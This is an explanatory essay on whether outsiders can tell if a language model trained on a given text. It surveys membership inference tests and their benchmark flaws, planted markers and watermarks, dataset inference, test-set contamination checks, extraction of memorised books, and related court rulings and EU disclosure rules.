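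A refined score that allows for the noise in each document raised the detection rate to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each type of document helped more, but very unevenly. With the original score, the test then detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and 5.5% of arXiv papers. Detection of arXiv papers also rose with repetition, from 6% for papers used once in training to 14% for those used twice, 41% for four times and 79% for eight times. These rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition above one.

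A text that has been copied many times is easier to detect than one that appeared on a single web page. This helps the novelist only if the copies are of her book itself, since the model can also learn its contents from reviews and summaries.

AI2's reference model was better than any an outsider would normally have. A second model AI2 had trained on the same data in a different order did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.745. An outsider could in principle train a model like the second one, but only if the developer had published its data and methods. The AUC was 0.603 when the reference was an earlier version of OLMo, which anyone can download.

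### Benchmarks that tested for dates

These results differ from the AUCs of 0.8 or 0.9 that many earlier papers reported, mostly because of how those papers chose their non-members. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, takes its members from Wikipedia text written before 2017 and its non-members from text written after 2023, which older models can't have trained on. The two groups therefore differ in age as well as membership, and readers can often tell the newer text from its content, such as a mention of a referendum held in February 2023.

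According to Banaei and colleagues, simple classifiers by Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr beat the best reported membership inference attacks on several benchmarks by looking only at the texts, without using the model. A high score on those benchmarks therefore doesn't show that an attack can detect what a model trained on. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) instead took members (texts in the training data) and non-members from the same sources, and the attacks it tried did little better than guessing.

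The table compares the AUCs of several tests under four ways of choosing the texts. WikiMIA separates the texts by date. Kim and colleagues took random texts from early and late in OLMo's training and tested versions of the model that had not yet been trained on the late ones. Shi and colleagues matched members and non-members on word use and, where possible, on date and quality. Banaei and colleagues used coin flips within matched pairs.

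| Test | Different dates (WikiMIA) | Random texts (Kim) | Matched texts (Shi) | Coin flips (Banaei) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Zlib | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Min-K% | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| ReCaLL | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.46 | not tested |
| EM-MIA | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.57 | not tested |

Shi and colleagues' results are higher partly because they include purpose-built mathematics exercises. The better tests had an average AUC of 0.86 on those and 0.59 on everything else. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the AUC reached 0.99 for a larger model, OLMo 3 32B. Membership tests may therefore help check some exercise sets even though they fail on ordinary prose. The researchers also confirmed that a classifier given only the words, without access to the model, scored close to 0.50 on every type of text.

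*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned the comparison of early and late texts into a general method. Developers shuffle their data, so the texts used before and after any point in training come from the same distribution. Researchers can therefore build a fair benchmark from any open model with public training data and saved intermediate versions.

### Newer methods on old benchmarks

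Kim and colleagues' EM-MIA has the best WikiMIA score in the table. It starts with rough membership scores from another test. It then puts each text in front of every other text, as ReCaLL does, and checks how well that separates the likely members from the likely non-members. Texts that separate them well are probably non-members, so the method updates the scores and repeats.

EM-MIA is good at finding two groups in a collection, whatever makes them different. Its AUC was at least 0.97 when Kim and colleagues chose members and non-members on dissimilar topics, but about 0.5 when they chose similar ones. Shi and colleagues found that when they stopped matching members with non-members, EM-MIA's AUC rose by 0.42 on one collection of mathematical web pages, while the zlib score's AUC fell by 0.31. A mismatch can therefore also make a test look worse than it is.

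SimMIA needs only a model's text output, which would make it far more useful to outsiders. In *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, Yi and Li (2026) give the model the beginning of a passage, ask repeatedly for the next word, and measure how close the answers are in meaning to the actual word. They do this for every word in the passage, then repeat the process after placing unrelated passages from outside the training data before it. They treat a larger drop in closeness as evidence that the passage was in the training data. They report AUCs of 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.76 for GPT-5 and 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

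But the members in that test were Wikipedia passages about events from 2015 and 2016, and the non-members were about events from March to September 2025. A model trained on newspapers from 2016 but not on Wikipedia would also predict the older passages more easily. The results are equally consistent with SimMIA detecting whether a passage was in the training data and with it detecting whether the training data covered the event.

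Yi and Li also tested SimMIA on older open models, using a benchmark that doesn't split texts by date, and its average AUC was about 0.70. But they used a version of the benchmark filtered for overlap with the training data, and filtering can make the remaining non-members unusual. Plain loss scored 0.72 to 0.74 on this version, far above its score on random texts, which suggests members and non-members were again easy to tell apart.

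Other methods use signals from inside the model. *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (2025) uses the activity of individual neurons, and *AttenMIA* (2026) uses attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Internal signals may well contain more information than token probabilities, but these methods still need a fair comparison, since a model's neurons can also respond differently to unfamiliar events or topics. Neither Banaei and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested methods of this kind, so the controlled results above don't show how well they work.

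### The missing null distribution

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a much better test couldn't prove that the developer of a large closed model trained it on a given text. To show that a flag is convincing, the accuser has to give the test's false-positive rate, which here is the chance that it flags the text when the developer trained without it. Training without the text could have turned out in many ways, so estimating that rate means retraining the model without it, probably many times. The accuser doesn't have the rest of the data, the training methods or the money to do this, and so has no null distribution, which is the range of results the test would give if the text hadn't been in the training data.

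Accusers usually estimate a test's false positive rate from the share of other texts known to be outside the training data that it flags. Zhang and colleagues give an example where this goes wrong. A model trained without a text x has a loss of 0 on x half the time, by luck, and a loss of 1 otherwise, while its loss on every other unseen text is always 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would wrongly flag x half the time but never flag the other texts, so the estimated false positive rate would be 0.

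Taken alone, this example would rule out a lot of ordinary evidence. An essay detector's false-positive rate is also an average over many essays, and nobody can observe the other essays a student might have written to see how often the detector would flag them. An average is still informative about an item that is a fair draw from the group. Zhang and colleagues accept a version of this argument, in which the accuser ranks the text against alternatives that were equally likely to be published in its place. Their stronger objection is that accusers can almost never find such alternatives for an ordinary text.

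Texts from after the training cutoff differ in date from the texts being tested. An accuser could reduce this difference by comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff, such as arXiv papers one month apart, but then the test covers only those few weeks. The developer may also have collected its arXiv papers a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the papers being tested are in the training data. Published cutoff dates aren't always accurate either.

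Publication changes the rest of the web, which makes even unpublished drafts a flawed comparison, although they share an author and a subject with the published text. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose the name "Harry Potter" at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages, but not on the novels themselves, would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability. To get the right null distribution, the accuser would have to replace the name everywhere on the web and retrain the model.

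I find this argument convincing for closed models. For a fully open model, an outsider with enough computing power could train the missing comparison model, as Banaei and colleagues did for part of OLMo's training, though the published data would usually answer the question anyway. The argument also doesn't rule out getting a model to reproduce long passages word for word, or methods that create a valid comparison before publication, such as planting a random string in the text.

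### When the developer rephrases its data

Zhang and colleagues' argument concerns false accusations, but a developer that did use a book can also try to avoid detection. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) describe this as a dispute between three parties. A prosecutor offers a text and a test result, the accused developer may have rephrased the text before training, and a judge has to decide without seeing the training data.

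The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on original texts and other copies on paraphrases written by three commercial models. The paraphrasing software kept headings, citations and code but rewrote the prose, choosing versions that preserved the meaning but shared few words with the original. The researchers then ran eight membership tests using the original texts.

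When fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights, the average AUC on five collections was 0.66 to 0.69 for models trained on the originals and 0.56 to 0.60 for those trained on paraphrases. The strongest test, which used a reference model, caught 12% to 20% of members at a 1% false-positive rate after training on the originals, but only 3% to 8% after training on paraphrases. Removing names, numbers and dates as well brought most tests close to chance. The models still seemed to learn the material, since AI judges rated their answers to questions about it at least as highly, on average, after training on paraphrases as after training on the originals.

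Paraphrasing didn't hide everything, since the AUC stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. The experiment also covers only fine-tuning, with three passes over each text. Pretraining leaves a fainter trace, so a developer would have less to hide.

A negative result here is correct if the prosecutor claims that the developer trained on these exact words, but misleading if the claim is that the developer used the book, because somebody had to copy the book to rephrase it. A developer may also cause this problem unintentionally. When Banaei and colleagues trained OLMo on the source files of papers and tested it on text from the PDFs, only about 35% of the usual effect remained. An author who tests a clean manuscript may miss training on a badly scanned copy.

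Courts can use other evidence. Ertan and colleagues note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model. A membership test might help persuade a lawyer to ask for such documents, but it is a poor replacement for them.

### Privacy audits by the developer

Membership tests are more reliable when the developer runs them. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes a developer's audit of its own model before release from an outsider's claim against the developer. The developer knows what it trained on, can hold out texts at random, and can retrain without them if the model is small enough. Zhang and colleagues agree that the false-positive rate can be measured under these conditions.

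Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune a model on patient notes. It could choose 2,000 notes, train the model on a random half, and then test whether each of the 2,000 can be identified as training data. If the test flags 140 of the 1,000 notes used in training and only one of the 1,000 held out, an attacker with the same access could identify about one in seven of the training notes with few false alarms. The hospital could then make fewer training passes over the notes, or decide not to release the model.

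Rates like that are realistic for fine-tuned models, which train on small datasets and often pass over them several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) looks at the tokens that a model predicts wrongly and checks whether the model still gives the right token an unusually high probability. This test caught 14.0% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where earlier work had caught 1.8%. A hospital that had relied on the older test would have badly underestimated the risk, because an audit can miss leakage that a stronger test would detect.

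## Planted markers and tests on whole datasets

The hospital can trust its audit because it chose at random which notes to leave out. A novelist can't do that with a company's training data, but she can add a random string to her text before publishing it. This gives her the null distribution that ordinary membership tests lack. Someone who planted nothing can still test a whole collection of documents at once, but most of those tests need a fair comparison set.

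### The rank test

The test for a planted marker works like this:

1. Before publication, generate 1,000 random strings of the same length. Pick one at random, put it in the text and keep the other 999 secret.
2. When a model comes out, compute its loss on all 1,000 strings.
3. Rank the strings from lowest loss to highest.

If the developer didn't train on the published string, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. Its chance of coming first is 1/1,000, and that is the p-value. If it comes seventh, the p-value is 0.007. In general, Zhang and colleagues prove that if there are N strings and the tester flags the model whenever the published one is among the top k,

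false-positive rate ≤ k/N.

The proof doesn't require the training data or a retrained model. Some strings may be easier for the model to predict than others, but each was equally likely to be the published one. A meaningless string also avoids the Harry Potter problem, because reviewers and fans have no reason to repeat it. A site that copies the whole text will copy the string too, so ranking first shows that the developer trained on some copy of the text, not necessarily the author's.

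The author also has to show that she chose honestly, for example by depositing the full list with a notary beforehand. Otherwise she could invent 999 strings afterwards to which any model would assign a low probability. If she tests 50 models that never trained on her text, there is about a 5% chance that at least one will rank her string first.

### How many copies a marker needs

The rank test limits false accusations, but it detects a developer's use of marked data only if the model has memorized the marker. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, added random strings to documents and trained small models on them. Marking more documents made detection stronger, with little gain beyond 200. Longer strings also helped, because averaging the loss over more tokens narrows the null distribution. The marker was harder to detect when other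 training data was added and easier to detect in larger models.

Wei and colleagues also tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, using hashes that were in its training data by chance. Hashes are long strings of random-looking characters, and people often post them on Stack Exchange. The researchers compared the model's loss on these hashes with its loss on new random ones, and could reliably detect hashes that occurred more than 90 times. One 128-character hash was about ten standard deviations from the average for the random ones after 12 occurrences, but 32-character hashes gave strong results only above 100 occurrences.

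It is harder to detect what small models were trained on. Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to expose copying, and Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried the same idea with machine-written passages in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. They inserted these passages, called traps, into thousands of public-domain books, which then went into the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The table shows the AUC of their best test, which compares the model's loss on a trap with that of a reference model.

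| Length of trap | 10 copies in the book | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The books averaged about 98,000 tokens, so adding 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap would roughly double a typical book's length, which novelists would be unlikely to accept. A news site could spread the copies over thousands of articles and hide them from readers. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a standard web crawler collected it.

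The difference between 90 copies and 1,000 probably comes mostly from the models. BLOOM has about 135 times as many parameters as the smaller model and was trained on roughly an eighth as much text. Neither figure shows how many copies an author would need for a current commercial model.

### Publishing one of several rewordings

An author can avoid strange strings by making the wording itself the marker. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, have a language model reword each document several times, using a green-list watermark with a different key for each version. The author publishes one version and keeps the others. For each document i, the tester later computes

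d(i) = perplexity of the published version − average perplexity of the private versions.

Training on the published versions should make these differences negative on average. A paired t-test checks this with

t = average d / (standard deviation of d / √n),

where n is the number of documents. Pairing removes most of the variation in difficulty, since every version of a document has the same content.

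All the versions have to come from the same process. If the author published her own prose and compared it with AI rewordings, a model's general preference for AI-written text could look like evidence about training.

Rastogi and colleagues reworded four sets of test questions and added them to the 6.7 billion tokens used to further train a one-billion-parameter model. Each question appeared only once, yet the p-values were all 0.0007 or lower. About 600 questions were enough for a p-value near 0.001, and keeping more than five private versions hardly helped. The method also detected training on 44 blog posts, with a p-value of 0.0024, when the researchers treated each paragraph as a separate item.

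These numbers are far better than those for traps, but the experiment was easier. The model was trained on the marked text at a late stage, on a small amount of data, and the effect of a document fades as training continues. The t-test also counts every document as separate evidence, which is safest if the author draws the published key separately for each one. A single key for the whole collection might by chance favour words to which the model already gives high probability. In 12 checks on texts the models had not been trained on, the lowest p-value was 0.07, about what chance would produce.

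Authors also have to accept the rewording. The researchers showed scientists reworded versions of 40 abstracts the scientists had written. The scientists were happy with 28 as they stood and wanted changes to the other 12.

Several newer methods build on these ideas. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) uses membership scores to choose among paraphrases, so that the marking doesn't create a false signal. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) limits the false-positive rate without needing token probabilities. It reliably detected three benchmarks in the fine-tuning data of four models, though fine-tuning leaves a stronger trace than pretraining. *SLIM* (2026) lets owners of a tiny share of the training data plant text that makes a model's behaviour unstable in places they can check. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes hiding a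 few sequences in each document.

### Adding up weak signals

Dataset inference is for collections that nobody marked. It asks whether a developer trained on a body of work, such as all of a writer's essays, and combines many membership scores that are nearly useless alone. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, set it out for language models:

1. The author supplies suspect passages and private ones from the same source, such as unpublished drafts.
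2. The tester computes 52 membership scores for each passage, and uses half the passages to learn which combination of scores best separates the two groups.
3. The tester applies that combination to the other half, and a t-test checks whether the suspect passages look more familiar to the model.

Suppose the combined score is 0.1 standard deviations higher for passages in the training data. For a single passage, that is an AUC of about 0.53. With n passages in each group,

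z = 0.1 × √(n/2),

so 1,000 passages give a z-score of 2.2 and a p-value of about 0.013.

Maini and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data, the Pile, is public. The p-value was below their threshold of 0.1 for all 20 parts of the Pile. Comparing held-out passages with other held-out passages produced no false positives. Still, a threshold of 0.1 allows the test to wrongly flag up to one in ten datasets that a model was not trained on, which is too many for a court.

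The formula gives the same z-score whatever causes the difference of 0.1. If the private drafts are slightly rougher than the published essays, that roughness will look like proof of training when the test uses a thousand passages.

Dataset inference can wrongly report training even when the data is split at random. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, shuffled one blogger's posts, fine-tuned a model on some of them, and compared two groups of posts that the model had never seen. The test wrongly reported training every time, with p-values of 0.002 or less, although a text classifier could barely tell the groups apart. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to differences in topic between posts. I suspect the test made the problem worse by treating 25 passages from the same post as 25 independent pieces of evidence, even though they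 share a topic. Comparing whole posts would be fairer, but few authors have written enough of them.

Many benchmarks come with separate training and test questions, which dataset inference can compare. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried this on three sizes of OLMo 2. The method correctly flagged the GSM8K training questions for all three. It also flagged the training questions of MMLU and DROP, which the researchers say OLMo 2 never trained on. This may be because the training and test questions differ in difficulty or style.

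### Making the comparison set

Zhao and colleagues tried to generate the missing comparison set. GPT-4 paraphrases of the suspect texts didn't work, because a classifier could distinguish them from the originals with an AUC of 0.99. Instead, they cut the texts into short passages, trained a language model on some of them, and had it write new endings for the others. With these endings, the classifier's AUC fell to 0.52.

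Because some difference always remains, they also train two classifiers to separate real endings from synthetic ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the scores improve the separation, the model must contain information about the real endings that isn't visible in the text.

At a threshold of 0.05, the test gave the right answer for both the training data and the held-out data in all 16 parts of the Pile that they tested. But four of the 16 held-out sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so those four would have been false positives at the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used.

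The method also needs a lot of text. Zarzecki and colleagues repeated it with 2,000 documents per set, about the size of a benchmark. It detected none of the 16 cases of real training and wrongly flagged four of the 16 held-out cases. The generator had too little to learn from, and its endings were easy to recognize. With a generator trained on nearly all the available text, the test produced no false positives but still detected only seven of the 16 training cases. A writer with a few dozen essays is therefore unlikely to get a usable result.

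### The order of the test questions

Some benchmarks already contain a random marker, which is the order of their questions. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, compare the probability of the whole file in its published order with its probability after shuffling. If the order was arbitrary, a model that never saw the file has no reason to prefer it. With m random shuffles,

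p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (m + 1).

With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't go below 0.01. Oren and colleagues get lower values by dividing the file into about 50 blocks and shuffling within each one. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from the log-probability of the published order, then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

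They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. The statistical test missed all three sets that appeared once and detected every set that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below one in a billion. In further experiments, it began to work reliably when a set appeared about four times.

Tests of public models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B found little sign of widespread contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of science questions. Even without any contamination, there is about a 3% chance of at least one result that low across the 31 combinations of model and benchmark, so this is only a hint of contamination.

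The guarantee fails if the published order has a pattern, such as similar questions next to each other. Oren and colleagues suspected such a pattern in at least 14 of MMLU's subject files. Benchmark authors can prevent this by shuffling their questions before release and saying so. The test misses contamination if the developer shuffled the questions, paraphrased them or mixed them with other material.

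### Contamination after pretraining

Later training stages often involve that kind of mixing. Developers fine-tune models on collections of questions and answers, and may openly include a benchmark's training questions, as AI2 did with GSM8K. Using the test questions would be a more serious problem, so an auditor has to find out which part of the benchmark the developer used.

Zarzecki and colleagues found that current tests can't reliably detect whether a model was trained on a given dataset. They ran dataset inference on seven medical models. It missed the training questions from one medical exam set in all seven models, and those from another in three. It didn't wrongly flag any test questions, but it misses too much for a negative result to show that a model wasn't trained on a dataset.

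They also tried CoDeC, which shows the model another example from the same dataset and checks whether its predictions get worse. Examples should help with unfamiliar material but add little, or even interfere, when the model has already learned the dataset. CoDeC roughly separated pretraining sources from unseen benchmarks, but often gave similar scores to the training and test parts of the same dataset. Across all the methods and models with known answers, 201 of 335 results were correct.

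Reinforcement learning on test questions may be even harder to detect. A model can be rewarded for correct answers without learning to predict the wording of the questions, so tests based on the probability of that wording could miss the training even though it raised the model's score. The experiments by Zarzecki and colleagues cover fine-tuning data, not reinforcement learning.

### Traces of watermarked text

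A watermark in AI-generated text can also act as a planted marker. If a developer trains a new model on text with a green-list watermark, the new model learns to produce green tokens slightly more often. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls this effect radioactivity. To detect it, the owner of the watermark key can generate a lot of text with the new model and count the green tokens.

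If the green list covers 25% of the vocabulary and 27% of the 10,000 tokens the new model writes are green, the green-list formula gives a z-score of 4.6. A single short answer would be too little text to detect this difference. The tester should count repeated phrases only once because they aren't independent evidence.

The researchers could tell with high confidence whether someone had fine-tuned a model on watermarked output, but detecting training on unwatermarked output was difficult in realistic conditions. Zhang and colleagues cite work that could detect training on watermarked text when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

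In a dispute over distillation, such a trace would be stronger evidence than a similar writing style, though the developer could still have found the watermarked answers on the web. A separate key for each suspicious account would tie the trace to that account's answers. Anthropic announced its watermark only in August 2026, so the watermark is unlikely to help with answers collected from Claude before then.

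### Cleaning and hidden probabilities

Markers have to be in the text before the developer collects it. An author can mark a new edition of an old book, but the test result applies only to that edition.

A developer may also delete markers without looking for them. Removing duplicate documents doesn't affect a trap if the documents containing it differ, but removing repeated passages would destroy it. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly, so that they survive the removal of repeated passages. A developer who knows about the traps could still target them. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) plants invented facts in ordinary prose, which filters are less likely to catch. Invented facts would be a poor choice for a newspaper, even in text that its readers can't see.

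Replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets keeps a marker invisible to readers, but it disrupts how models split words into tokens. In tests by Rastogi and colleagues, this lowered Mistral 7B's score on a set of trivia questions from 67% to 46%, so protecting a benchmark this way would make its scores unreliable.

The rank test, STAMP, standard dataset inference and the permutation test all need token probabilities, which most commercial services hide. The tester can instead ask a model about the invented facts and check whether it prefers the planted answers to alternatives. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) fine-tunes the suspect model on part of a dataset and measures how much its answers to the rest change, so it works only where the provider allows fine-tuning. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) needs only ordinary answers, but it can fail if the developer used less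 than half of the dataset. Maini and colleagues expect a trusted third party, such as law enforcement, to obtain the probabilities and run the test. For a planted marker, the third party would need 1,000 loss values from the developer, which is much less to ask for than access to the training data.

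## Extracting memorised text and checking training records

A novelist who planted nothing in her book can still get strong evidence of training if a model reproduces its text. Models memorize some of their training text, meaning their weights hold enough information to reproduce it. Getting a model to output this text is called extraction. Ordinary membership tests lack a null distribution, but a long word-for-word match is strong evidence even without a precise one, because a model that never saw the text would almost never produce it.

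### How unlikely a long match is

Suppose a model has a perplexity of 20 on a novel it never saw. The chance that it continues a passage with exactly the author's next 50 tokens, or about 37 words, is roughly

(1/20)^50 ≈ 10^(−65).

Some passages are much easier to predict than average. But even if the model gave every token a probability of one half, the chance would be about one in 10^15.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired each of four books from the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with a book by the same author published after the model was trained. After they removed quotations from older works, the model assigned the most predictable 50-token passage in each newer book a probability of about 10^(−27) to 10^(−21).

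Short matches are much weaker evidence. The same researchers gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 newer ones. It completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions would have happened without any training on the passage. With 50 tokens, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and only one newer passage, which turned out to have been in the training data. The difference in date between the two groups can't plausibly explain 50 identical tokens in a row.

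### Matches with another explanation

A model can reproduce a famous passage without having been trained on the book that quotes it. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced four short extracts from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They were widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

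The same applies to the author's own words, because web scrapes contain duplicates and near-duplicates from many sources, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out. The matching text could have come from a pirate site, a licensed edition or a fan page. A match on one page is also weak evidence about the rest of the book.

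Many chatbots can also search the web while they answer. A chatbot that has just opened a page can copy from it without having trained on it, so the tester has to turn search off.

A prompt can reveal some of the text that a model is being tested on. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) makes this objection to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. The prompts contained detailed summaries of each excerpt, which often included phrases from the book. The models wrote 100 versions of every excerpt, and the researchers counted any run of five words that matched text anywhere in the book. They discarded words that also appeared in the prompt, but didn't run the same test on books the models hadn't seen. Some matches were hundreds of words long, and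 Cooper accepts those as genuine. The headline percentages are much less reliable, yet prospective plaintiffs had already asked about citing them in court.

### The probability of an exact continuation

The standard extraction test splits a 100-token passage in half. The tester prompts the model with the first half and checks whether it produces the second half exactly. This gives only a yes or a no, although a model that varies its output might produce the text once in three attempts or once in a million. A better measure is the probability of the exact continuation,

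p = p(51) × p(52) × … × p(100) = exp( Σ log p(i) ),

where p(i) is the probability that the model gives to the real i-th token after seeing all the real tokens before it.

The tester can compute p without generating any text, by running the whole passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the actual tokens in the second half. If each token has a probability of 99%, p is about 61%. At 90% each, p is 0.5%, so the passage would appear about once in 200 attempts. The calculation needs token probabilities, which in practice limits it mostly to open-weight models.

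### How much models memorize

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to 200 books and 14 models. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and counted a continuation as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted continuation.

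Most models had memorized little of most books, but there were large exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers could make the model generate a nearly exact copy of the entire book from the first few words of its first chapter. The table compares the book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its training data. All three models were trained on Books3, a pirated collection that contains both books.

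| Model | *Harry Potter*, p at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, p at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Models of similar size can also differ widely. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Averages hide this variation. Only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, and anyone who didn't look at individual titles would conclude from that figure that memorization is rare.

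Commercial models can reproduce most of a book too. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, counting only nearly verbatim stretches of at least 100 words. Most attempts on 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and a novel published after the models' training yielded nothing. The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorised.

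Membership tests barely help with extraction. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) had a 1.3-billion-parameter model write 20 candidate continuations for each of 1,000 training passages. Picking the most probable candidate gave the exact text 50.8% of the time, and using the best membership score raised this to 51.3%. Membership scores can correct for some texts being easier to predict than others, but candidates that continue the same passage probably differ little in this way.

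Nearly half of the top choices were therefore wrong, even though the test used passages chosen to be fairly easy to extract. That is a serious problem for someone trying to recover unknown private data, but an author can check the output against the original.

### Why a failed extraction proves nothing

Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, yet almost none of the book can be extracted from the model. Extraction alone would have given Kadrey almost no evidence that Meta used it.

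A different prompt may also succeed where the first one failed. With the same model, Cooper and colleagues got about 12.5% coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* using 50-token prompts and nearly 80% using 800-token prompts. GPT-4.1 refused to continue *Harry Potter* after the first chapter, so the 4.0% is weak evidence of how much of the book is in its weights.

Some memorized text is almost impossible to extract by sampling. Cooper and colleagues (2026) counted a passage as memorized if its probability was higher than that of any passage in the matching newer book. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts. A tester making a thousand attempts per second would typically need longer than the age of the universe to extract a passage with a probability of 10^(−21). But the 68.5% figure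 relies on a single comparison book, so it has no measured false-positive rate.

### Memorized text in court

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German music rights society, in its case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songwriters. The court ordered OpenAI to stop, disclose information and pay damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court dismissed a separate claim that altered lyrics with a wrong attribution had violated the songwriters' personality rights.

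GEMA asked ChatGPT for song lyrics, such as the chorus of "Atemlos", and compared the answers with the originals. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that this was enough to convince the court that the model had memorized the lyrics. The court held that both the memorization and the copies in ChatGPT's answers were reproductions under copyright law. The lyrics of popular songs are on many websites, so GEMA couldn't tell from the answers where OpenAI had found them.

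That ruling was still under appeal when the same court decided GEMA's case against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026) from the German music site laut.de. The case concerned six songs. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reported that the court again ruled mostly for GEMA and found Suno liable for damages, though the amount remained open. This ruling wasn't final either. In this case, the evidence went beyond the model's output, because Suno admitted using some songs, including "Forever Young", during development.

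The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges heard research on extraction and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, a British court had not accepted that an image model contains copies of its training pictures. The courts disagree about what legally counts as a copy, which a better extraction test wouldn't settle.

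In the two US cases decided by early 2026, against Anthropic and Meta, the authors who sued had not shown substantial extraction of their books, and both judges noted this. Cooper and colleagues think memorization claims are poorly suited to class actions, because a model may have memorized one plaintiff's book and almost nothing of another's.

### What developers have to disclose

Training records could answer the novelist's question directly. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, although they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. Under the official template, developers name the large public datasets they used and describe licensed and other private data in general terms. They also list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken,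 though smaller companies can list fewer.

If someone posted the novel on an obscure website, that site probably won't be on the list. Even if the site is listed, the summary doesn't show which of its pages the developer used. The novelist can check for her book only if a named dataset is searchable, as Books3 was after *The Atlantic* published a search tool for it in 2023. The regulator won't do this check for her, because the Act's recitals rule out a "work-by-work assessment" of training data for copyright compliance.

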